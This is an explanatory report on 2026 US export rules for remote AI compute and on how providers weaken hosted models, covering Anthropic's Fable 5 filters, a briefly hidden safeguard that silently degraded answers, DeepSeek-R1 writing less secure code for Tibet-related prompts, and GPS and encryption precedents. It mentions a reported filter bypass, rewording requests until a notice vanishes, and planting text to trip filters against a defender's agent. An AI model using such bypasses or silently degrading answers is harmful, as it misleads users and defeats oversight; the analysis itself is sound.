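The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

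The rule deals with companies that can't buy advanced American chips and rent them in another country instead, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed in Singapore. In January 2026, BIS had already begun requiring some applicants for chip licences to list their remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The November rule goes much further. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

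"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or across several that work as one. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP for each chip
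- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is therefore about 758 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. A Chinese company that stayed under it could serve a strong model to many users but could hardly train a new frontier model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them could just hold the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3, and 758 could hold about 21 copies, or somewhat fewer in practice because the chips also need memory to run the model. Training with 10^26 operations would take 758 H100s more than four years at full speed, and real training runs are well below full speed.

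The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue (National Law Review, 2026). The rule excludes computing that only runs commercial recommendation systems. Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

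BIS's approach here avoids the legal weakness in the June letter. A chip is clearly an item and shipping it abroad is clearly an export, so BIS could attach a condition to the chip on who may use it remotely without having to argue that renting computing is itself an export. This shows that BIS can control remote use with a clearer limit and a more conventional legal basis, though it doesn't prove that BIS doubts its June theory.

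### What remains open for models

The November rule has no equivalent control on access to models. It removed 4E091, the only entry for models on the control list, along with the rule on weights produced abroad. A developer that wants to send closed weights to a data centre in Germany now has no AI-specific entry to check, though BIS could still stop the transfer with an is-informed letter.

Some provisions might affect hosted models indirectly. BIS's new control covers computing provided "to or for" a company from a listed country. That clearly includes renting chips to a Chinese developer. It might also include running an American model in a Malaysian data centre to answer a Chinese company's prompts, if the volume were large enough, because the data centre would be computing for that company. The customer in Berlin is outside the rule either way, unless her employer has a parent company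 in one of the listed countries.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models, with technical thresholds, in a temporary category it keeps for new technologies. Foreign customers would then at least know in advance which models might need a licence. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

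The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress in early July 2026, would answer the question about access more directly. Under it, BIS would no longer need to stretch the word "release" to cover a prompt and an answer. The agency would still have to show that a given model is an item the regulations cover, and then decide which users need a licence. The bill could leave the customer in Berlin worse off, because it would remove the best legal objection to the June order before anyone had written rules to limit the next one.

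## Weakened versions of a model for the public or for foreigners

A customer in Berlin who keeps her access may still get something weaker than the provider's best model. The provider may have good safety reasons for this and may tell her about it. She can plan around the weakening if the provider's method shows her a notice, but she may not notice a method that only makes answers slightly worse.

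### How a provider can serve less than its best

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests by showing it examples in which declining is the right answer. The user sees a polite reply that explains the refusal. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of each request, but the refusals become part of the weights, so the developer may have to train and run a second version to give an approved customer a model that refuses less.

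A filter is a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and can stop the exchange. When it does, the user sees an error or a short notice. The provider pays for extra computing on every request and annoys customers whose harmless requests it blocks. But it can set the filter differently for each account, which lets it serve the public and approved customers from the same weights.

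With routing, a filter sends the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. The user still gets an answer and, if the provider is open about the switch, a notice naming the model that wrote it. The provider has to keep the weaker model available, but that model usually costs less to run, and a customer who gets a decent answer is less likely to leave.

A provider can also offer some customers a smaller or older model. Those customers see a different model name in the menu, as Cursor's users did while OpenAI withheld Astra from them. The provider gives up what they would have paid for the newer model.

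A provider can also reduce quality without announcing it, by adding hidden instructions to the prompt, allowing less computing time for each answer, or storing the weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run. The user still sees an ordinary answer. Since some of these changes save money, a drop in quality doesn't need a political explanation. The main risk to the provider is that customers find out, because they will then suspect that every disappointing answer comes from a weakened model.

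### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they differ in their safeguards. Anthropic published enough test results to show roughly what the public version lost.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned to let a small number of biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry filters.

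Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as the model runs, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The provider therefore runs the second check, which takes more computing power, on only part of the traffic.

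When a request triggers the filter in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The API by default blocks the request and returns a code giving the reason. Developers can set their program to retry with another model, or turn on automatic routing.

The engineer at the Portuguese water company could easily run into this, because she wants the model to look for flaws in control software, as an attacker would. Anthropic's filters block such ambiguous requests on purpose. If her program can't handle a refusal, the check stops.

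#### What the public version lost

The system card includes these scores, with Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Building working attacks on a version of Firefox | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

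Fable 5 performed almost as well as Mythos 5 on ordinary programming and computer use, but it lost nearly all of Mythos 5's extra hacking ability. Anthropic didn't report separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because the filters fired so consistently that it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. In one test, which asked for attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, which means the model had usually done some work on the attack before the filters fired.

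The command-line test falls between these extremes. Its tasks are ordinary coding tasks, yet about 93 of Fable 5's 445 attempts (20.9%) set off a filter, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, most of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. With so few attempts, chance could explain a couple of the 3.7 points. The high rate of switching still suggests that a programmer who works at a command line all day would notice the filters far more than someone drafting letters.

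The filters block some legitimate work entirely. Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation, because the filters block that kind of task. Engineers sometimes need to rebuild old software this way when its source code has been lost.

#### How often the filters were wrong

Anthropic reports that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, and it averages over very different users. A virologist might see a notice in nearly every conversation even if a historian goes months without one.

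Fable 5 looks much better on a second measure, refusing 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable questions through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's chat app. But the test presumably didn't count a question as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it in Fable's place. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 rarely turned people away, but weak evidence of how often they got the model they had chosen.

Biology users fared worst. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many it knew were harmless. It explained that some vaccine and drug research looks very much like weapons research, and that better filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That seems a fair trade for programmers, who got Fable 5 sooner, but the earlier launch gave biologists little that they couldn't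 already get from an existing model.

In Anthropic's tests, an August update made Fable 5 switch to a weaker model about 85% less often on biology-related questions. Fable 5 still switched for questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic considered it not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### What Anthropic tightened before July

Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. The margin was already larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported only got the model to do routine defensive work that falls within this margin.

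Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The June order therefore left the whole public, including Americans, with a somewhat more restricted Fable 5 than the one released three weeks earlier.

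When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, although the filters were still more likely to be triggered than those on Opus 5.

However, the model that answers in Fable's place has fallen behind newer releases. In June, the system card described this substitute as the most recent Opus model. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, but flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8 in most applications, even though Opus 5.5 was available. Anthropic probably keeps the older model because the newer ones are better at hacking. Meanwhile, the models available to approved customers improved on Anthropic's test of cyberattack scenarios, from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. A member of the public who asked for the same work would have got the same substitute as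 in June. If this continues, the gap between the two groups will grow with each release, even if Anthropic adds no new restrictions.

Terms of use can also keep customers from using the best model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring business customers to let it store their traffic with models of this class for 30 days. A ministry that did not allow this storage would have had to stay with an older model. By November, Anthropic was preparing a system to run the safety checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic storing their traffic.

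### The safeguard that gave no notice

Fable 5 launched with one restriction that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to requests for help with building frontier models, including help with designing AI chips or the systems that run large training jobs. Anthropic said it worried that such help might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models.

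According to the system card's original wording, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by one of several methods. The company could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could also use a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour, or attach a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

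Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the system card, early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, so the methods could evidently do more than make answers vaguer.

Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though it found them frustrating, and called the hidden one the damaging part. Anthropic quickly backed down, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." By 11 June the company had revised the system card to say that requests flagged by the hidden filter would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with the visible filters.

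Anthropic gave a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears. A hidden safeguard doesn't give that feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expect fewer mistakes.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it ignores what happens after the filter makes a mistake. A university researcher who sees a notice can complain or use another model. Without one, she may spend a week on a bad design for her training system and blame herself. Anthropic also loses the complaints that would have shown the filter was wrong.

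The restriction depended on the work rather than the user's country, so it would have affected an American start-up as much as a foreign one. It could still have mattered a great deal to a government using Claude to help build a national model, because such a project needs the engineering help that Anthropic meant to degrade.

The public learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it in a 319-page document. Another provider could use the same methods without disclosing them.

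### Making answers less useful to copiers

In its February 2026 account of the copying campaigns by Chinese developers, Anthropic had already said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for unauthorised distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

A provider can hide part of the model's reasoning from everyone, as Google does with Gemini. It could also vary the wording or leave out steps only for accounts it suspects, which would fully count as a weakened version.

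Degrading answers for suspected accounts would also affect honest customers whom monitoring wrongly flags. If the provider degrades answers without telling them, these customers have no way of knowing they need to appeal.

With Fable 5, Anthropic openly sends requests that look like part of a distillation campaign to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. The copier can still train on Opus 4.8's answers, but not on Fable 5's. The copier can also see from the notices which requests were detected, a weakness Anthropic had tried to avoid with its hidden safeguard.

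### The two versions of Astra

OpenAI similarly limits the public version of GPT-6 Astra, while a small group of selected testers gets its fuller hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, such as a request to build an attack, whereas Fable 5 would pass that request to an older model.

The public's loss with Astra is much harder to measure. In Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2, Astra's score of 61% on cyberattack scenarios is labeled "GPT-6 Cyber". That looks like the restricted version, but the name alone doesn't show whether OpenAI trained it separately or only removed some filters. The table has no matching score for the public version.

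Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% in the same row, but the two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so the table also doesn't show that OpenAI's testers have a weaker tool than Anthropic's.

### Risk, identity and nationality

Fable 5's filters restrict by risk, based on what the user asks for, so the same prompt should get the same treatment in Lisbon as in Chicago. Anthropic's verification programmes for security teams and life scientists restrict by identity, so two people who send the same prompt can get answers of very different quality. Restriction by nationality depends on a person's citizenship or where a company has its headquarters, regardless of the request or how trustworthy the person is.

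The filter sends the Portuguese engineer's request to an older model. If her company passes verification, it can get a version with fewer blocks. Under the June order, a harmless request and a clean record would not have helped her without a licence.

The three can overlap in practice. Identity checks are often harder to pass from abroad, so a rule that requires them can leave foreigners with the weaker version more often, even if it doesn't mention citizenship.

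Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in June partly because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the company then changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. The change doesn't mean that Anthropic now collects this data from every user. If it did, it could obey another such order by cutting off only foreigners or giving them a weaker model. American customers would keep full access and so have less reason to press the government to withdraw the order.

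There is no public evidence that any provider has deliberately given users worse answers because of their nationality. The bans on whole countries and the June licence requirement openly restricted access. The code in Claude Code that reportedly flagged users in China is technically a closer case, since a provider has to recognise users before it can treat them differently, but the reports don't describe it changing answers.

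The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a hidden downgrade would leave little evidence. Anthropic ran hidden safeguards for two days, which shows that a provider can build a hidden downgrade. But a provider would need a strong motive to aim one at foreigners, who are paying customers and could leave if they found out.

### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

In a study published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave worse answers when a prompt mentioned certain people and places. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with more than a hundred short descriptions of who the code was for, and repeated each prompt five times. They ran the open-weight model themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the worse answers.

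When the prompt had no politically sensitive wording, 19% of the programs the model wrote had security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases.

The flaws could be deliberate sabotage, but the study contains no direct evidence of it, and CrowdStrike thought a side effect of training was more likely. Chinese rules require models to follow official political positions, and a model trained to respond negatively to certain names might carry some of that negativity into unrelated work such as coding. The training data might also pair those names with worse code. The results alone can't show which explanation is right, because each would lead to more flaws when the same words appear in a prompt.

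The size of the effect is also uncertain, because when researchers compare so many descriptions, the largest increase they find is probably partly luck. CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software and Chinese hackers, so it benefits from the finding. An independent replication would therefore be better evidence than further analysis of the same data.

The study tested the effect of words in a prompt, not the user's nationality, so a German who mentioned Tibet would have got the same code as a Tibetan who did. But Tibetan organisations are much more likely to mention Tibet, so a flaw like this can harm one group even if the provider knows nothing about its users. The risk also applies to open-weight models, because a copy on the user's own computers keeps whatever weaknesses the developer trained into it.

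### How an outsider could detect a silent change

An outsider can ask a model the same questions at regular intervals and compare the scores. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so a lower score may be due to chance.

Suppose a model used to answer 80% of test questions correctly and now answers 75%. On a test of 100 questions, that is a fall from 80 right answers to 75. The usual measure of chance variation in a score, the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions:

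- First run: √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) = 4.0 points
- Second run: √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.3 points
- Difference between the runs: √(4.0² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.9 points

A fall of 5 points is smaller than the ordinary variation of 5.9 points, so 100 questions are too few to tell whether the change is real. Statisticians usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and catches a real change at least 80% of the time. To meet that standard, the outsider needs about 1,094 questions in each run. This reduces the ordinary variation in the difference to about 1.8 points, well below the 5-point fall.

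Asking the same questions in both runs can reduce the number of questions needed, because only those whose result changes matter. If 7% of all the questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 280 questions are enough. The reduction is smaller if the model's answers vary a lot even when nobody has changed it.

Two runs of 1,094 questions, with 2,000-token answers, would produce about 4.4 million tokens and cost about $219 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. Someone who ran the test every week would get two or three a year even if the model never changed, so they should repeat any surprising result before accusing anyone.

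A general test would also have missed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so 1,094 typical requests would include about 0.33 affected requests on average. To find it, a tester would have had to ask many questions about training large models, perhaps from an account that Anthropic's filter classified as a rival developer's.

#### Comparing the answers themselves

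A more sensitive method compares the answers themselves, whether or not they are right. The outsider asks each question several times, collects the answers, and tests whether two such collections could plausibly have come from the same model. A change in the weights may alter the wording even when it is too small to affect the score.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from 31 services that sell access to Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights, which the researchers could run themselves. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of the published weights. In trials with known alterations, the test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting the change, using an average of ten answers per prompt. A different software setting or an attempt to save memory can also change the answers, so the result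 doesn't mean that 11 companies cheated.

An outsider has no such reference copy of Fable 5 or Astra. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting when a provider substitutes a lightly compressed copy of the same model, or swaps models for only some requests. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token reveal more, but many providers don't disclose them, and a dishonest one could falsify them. The paper's most promising remedy is secure hardware that can prove which model ran. This requires the provider's cooperation, so it would help an honest company show good faith more than it would help a customer catch a dishonest one.

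Switching models caused trouble for testers even when it was disclosed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. They also had to choose whether to measure Fable 5 alone or what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions.

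The Portuguese water company could test for a country-based downgrade by asking a partner in Chicago to send the same questions at the same time, using the same account type and settings. Both should keep the questions private, because a provider that recognised a published test could answer it with the full-strength model. A consistent difference would show only that the two accounts got different service, and the companies would have to ask the provider why.

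## Earlier technologies exported in weakened form

The US government has weakened three other technologies for outsiders. It added errors to civilian satellite navigation, limited the encryption in exported software and restricted the AI chips that Nvidia could sell to China. Outsiders knew about all three restrictions and could measure them, so their effects are much better documented than those of a hidden model downgrade would be.

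### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has one signal for everybody and an encrypted one for the US military and its approved partners. Its designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military signal to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In March 1990, the Pentagon widened the gap by deliberately adding error to the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability.

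A GPS receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, so a timing error of 0.1 microseconds puts the distance off by 30 metres. Selective Availability varied the satellites' clocks by small, changing amounts, and could also broadcast slightly wrong orbits. Military receivers had keys that let them remove both errors.

With the error that Selective Availability added, a civilian GPS receiver was officially supposed to give a position within 100 metres of the true one 95% of the time. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a US government page, predicted 20 metres without the error. Actual results could be better than either figure. At a station in Kentucky, 95% of readings fell within 45 metres the day before Selective Availability ended and within 6.3 metres the day after, according to *Data From the First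 Week Without Selective Availability*. The station's receiver could correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, so a cheap handheld one would probably have done worse.

The policy also caused trouble for American troops. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* recounts that many of them carried civilian receivers in the Gulf War that they had bought or their families had sent, so the Pentagon turned the error off. The Pentagon did so again at the start of its operations in Haiti.

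Civilians found a way to correct the error without breaking any encryption. If a station on a precisely surveyed spot calculates that a satellite seems 40 metres too far away, it can broadcast that correction, and nearby receivers can subtract the 40 metres. This method, differential GPS, routinely gave accuracies close to 1 metre. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were themselves planning such systems, which would counteract the error the Pentagon was adding.

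Pentagon officials replied that an enemy would find differential GPS harder to use than the plain civilian signal, and that US forces could jam or destroy the stations. The National Research Council thought any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also set up a station, which took less than an hour and was hard to detect. It concluded that the strategy of relying on Selective Availability "will ultimately fail", and recommended jamming the signals in a war zone.

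President Clinton promised in 1996 to stop degrading civilian GPS signals by 2006, but ended the practice at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), he cited the benefits to civilian users and said the United States could now deny GPS in a particular region instead. Accuracy improved around the world within a minute or two, and nobody had to modify a receiver. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signals.

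### How far fear of denial drove Galileo and BeiDou

Europe was considering its own system well before the error ended. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if Europe had no control over navigation systems that its safety depended on. The Commission also worried about future charges for GPS and wanted European companies to have a share of a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It had asked about joint development, but the United States would not share control of GPS. The European system was expected to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion.

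American officials found the fear of a shut-off hard to believe, and many suspected that Europe mainly wanted commercial advantage. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, says there was no chance that Washington would have shut off GPS for Europe. He still thinks Europe's reasons for Galileo were fundamentally political and included some distrust of the United States. He also thinks the threat of Galileo helped end Selective Availability six years early.

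The timing of the announcement supports him. The head of NASA flew to a navigation conference in Edinburgh to announce the change just as Europe was about to commit money to Galileo, according to Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*. Europe built Galileo anyway, and it began service in 2016. Better accuracy had removed one complaint about GPS but gave Europe no control over it. Fear of losing access was therefore a real motive for Galileo, alongside industrial policy and a wish for independence.

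The usual account traces China's BeiDou satellite navigation system to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when China fired three missiles towards the sea near Taiwan and lost track of two. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, quotes a retired senior officer who blamed an American denial of GPS and said the episode led China to build its own system. Millner, Maksim and Huhmann (2022), in *BeiDou*, also trace the decision to the crisis, but they mention only an unexpected disruption.

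Nobody has publicly proved that the United States interfered. The US government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability (2001)* says that Selective Availability "could not be applied on a regional basis", so it can't have been the method if the disruption was local, though local jamming would have been possible. The crisis can't have started the BeiDou programme, because the Chinese government's 2016 white paper dates the start of the first system to 1994, two years before the missiles. It probably did strengthen the case for a full global system, which China completed in 2020.

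### The 40-bit limit

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were short, usually 40 bits, so Netscape offered its browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. The government wanted encryption that was good enough for everyday use but weak enough for it to break, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

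Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Suppose a machine can test a billion keys a second:

- 40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys, which takes about 18 minutes
- 128 bits: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys, which takes about 10^22 years

On average, the machine would find the key after trying half the possibilities. A billion such machines would still need trillions of years to find a 128-bit key, which is vastly stronger than a 40-bit key despite being only about three times as long.

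The 40-bit limit on export encryption was meant to let the US government read foreigners' traffic, but people outside intelligence agencies could also search keys that short. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version of Netscape in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger computers.

Foreign programmers could also write strong encryption themselves, because the methods were in academic papers and open-source software. American companies complained that they were losing sales for no security benefit. The government moved most encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department in 1996 and loosened the rules on mass-market and open-source software in 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski count the export controls as a failure. That seems right in the long run, though many people abroad used the weaker versions for several years.

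### FREAK and Logjam

The weak modes remained in web software long after the law stopped requiring them. A browser and a secure website agree on an encryption method before they exchange anything private. In the 1990s, programmers included export-grade methods among the options so that American and foreign software could work together, and many server operators never switched them off.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, which used these leftovers. An attacker on the same network as the user, such as a café's Wi-Fi, intercepts the browser's request and changes it to specify export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which is the product of two secret primes. The browser should reject a key of a type it didn't request, but many programs had a bug that made them accept it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept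 export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker then finds the two primes and can decrypt the connection.

Finding the primes took less than 12 hours and cost about $50 in rented computing, according to Dark Reading's *FREAK Out*. An attacker didn't have to repeat this for every visitor, because servers typically kept using the same supposedly temporary key.

According to talk slides published by OSSIR (2015), a French computer security association, 37% of servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered the weak mode that March, and the share fell to 6.5% after the disclosure. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* gives a lower figure of 10%, but for popular sites only. The vulnerable sites included nsa.gov, the website of the government's codebreaking agency, so the weakness the government had once required for foreigners also affected visitors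 to one of its own sites.

The Logjam attack followed in May 2015 and affected 8% of popular sites. It forced connections down to a 512-bit version of Diffie-Hellman, a different method in which the two sides build a shared secret using a large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so a browser without FREAK's bug could still be vulnerable.

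The danger to most people was probably small, because both attacks required the attacker to be on the victim's network and companies soon fixed their software. But American users, who had never needed the weakened version, were still exposed to attack because of it 15 years after the rules changed.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of AI chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay just under the data-exchange limit, keeping the calculating speed of the A100 and H100 but slowing the links between chips.

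BIS closed that gap a year later with a rule that no longer depended on link speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which had full-speed links but about 15% of the H100's computing power. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 2,368, just below one of the new rule's thresholds, 2,400.

| Chip | Calculating power (TPP) | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
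|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | 15,840 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which matters because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory as it generates each token. Reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. When a chip serves only a few users at once, this reading takes up most of the time needed to generate each token. So although the H20 was poor for training, it was quite good for running models, which became more valuable as models began writing long chains of reasoning.

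The best-known model trained on the reduced chips is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report says the training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which excludes the cost of earlier experiments and of buying the chips.

DeepSeek's engineers rearranged the work to cope with the slow links. They limited each token to parts of the model on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic. This took some computing power and a lot of engineering, but they still trained V3, a model that matched leading American ones on many of DeepSeek's own tests. V3 is weaker evidence about the H20, because the H800, unlike the H20, kept all of the H100's calculating power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the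 company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

The policy has since changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US government required licences to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. That summer the government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. But Chinese regulators asked Nvidia whether the chip contained hidden controls, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

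In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an ordinary Nvidia chip with the H100's calculating power and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS put this into its rules in January 2026 by considering licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and certain memory limits. These limits excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so China was now offered an older product instead of a specially weakened one. In February Nvidia said the US government had approved small quantities, but that it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether the Chinese government would let them in. The November 2026 rule covers another route to the same chips by limiting the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad.

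### How well the comparison fits hosted models

GPS is the closest precedent for a hosted AI model, because its owner runs it centrally and can change the service without any change to users' equipment. In May 2000 the US government made civilian GPS more accurate by ending its deliberate degradation of the signal, and an AI provider could weaken a model just as quickly. Buyers of encryption software and chips keep what they bought. A company that bought Nvidia H800 chips before the export ban still has them, for example, but a customer of a hosted model loses it if the provider cuts off access.

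Most of these workarounds don't work for weakened AI models. A surveyor could measure the GPS error from a known position and subtract it, but no similar correction can restore the ability missing from a weakened model's answers. DeepSeek could rewrite its training software because it controlled the machines, whereas the Portuguese water company can do little more than change its prompts or its supplier.

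Weakening a hosted model is also easier to hide. Anyone could read the length of an encryption key or look up a chip's specifications, and the Pentagon published the accuracy of civilian GPS. A hosted model has no comparable number that a customer can check, so outsiders might take much longer to object if it were weakened, or might never notice.

The spread of strong encryption is also an imperfect guide, because cryptographers abroad already had the methods, while a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Rivals can distil some of the model's ability or train their own, but both take time. A restriction on a hosted model may therefore last longer than the 40-bit limit did.

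FREAK is relevant in one respect, because it showed that a weaker mode built for one group can be used against another. An attacker could in principle plant text in a file that triggers Fable 5's hacking filters, so that a defender's agent gets the older model or stops work. The provider could fix this centrally, without waiting for thousands of server operators to act, but would have to notice it first.

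Selective Availability also had opponents in the United States because it affected Americans as much as foreigners. The encryption limits cost American companies sales. Weakening a model only for foreigners would also cost those companies sales, but it would leave no American user worse off.

Galileo is probably the closest precedent. Ending the deliberate GPS error did not persuade Europe to rely on GPS, because Washington still controlled the system. Lutnick likewise lifted the June 2026 controls but kept the right to reconsider. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that assurances about AI are even harder to believe than those about GPS, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as their government. But those shareholders also want foreign revenue, which gives the companies a reason not to restrict foreign customers that the US Air Force, which provides GPS for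 free, never had.

Galileo began working 17 years after the Commission proposed it, and Europe could use GPS for free throughout. A country that starts building its own frontier model after a cut-off won't have the American one to use in the meantime.

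## Open-weight models and national AI as a fallback

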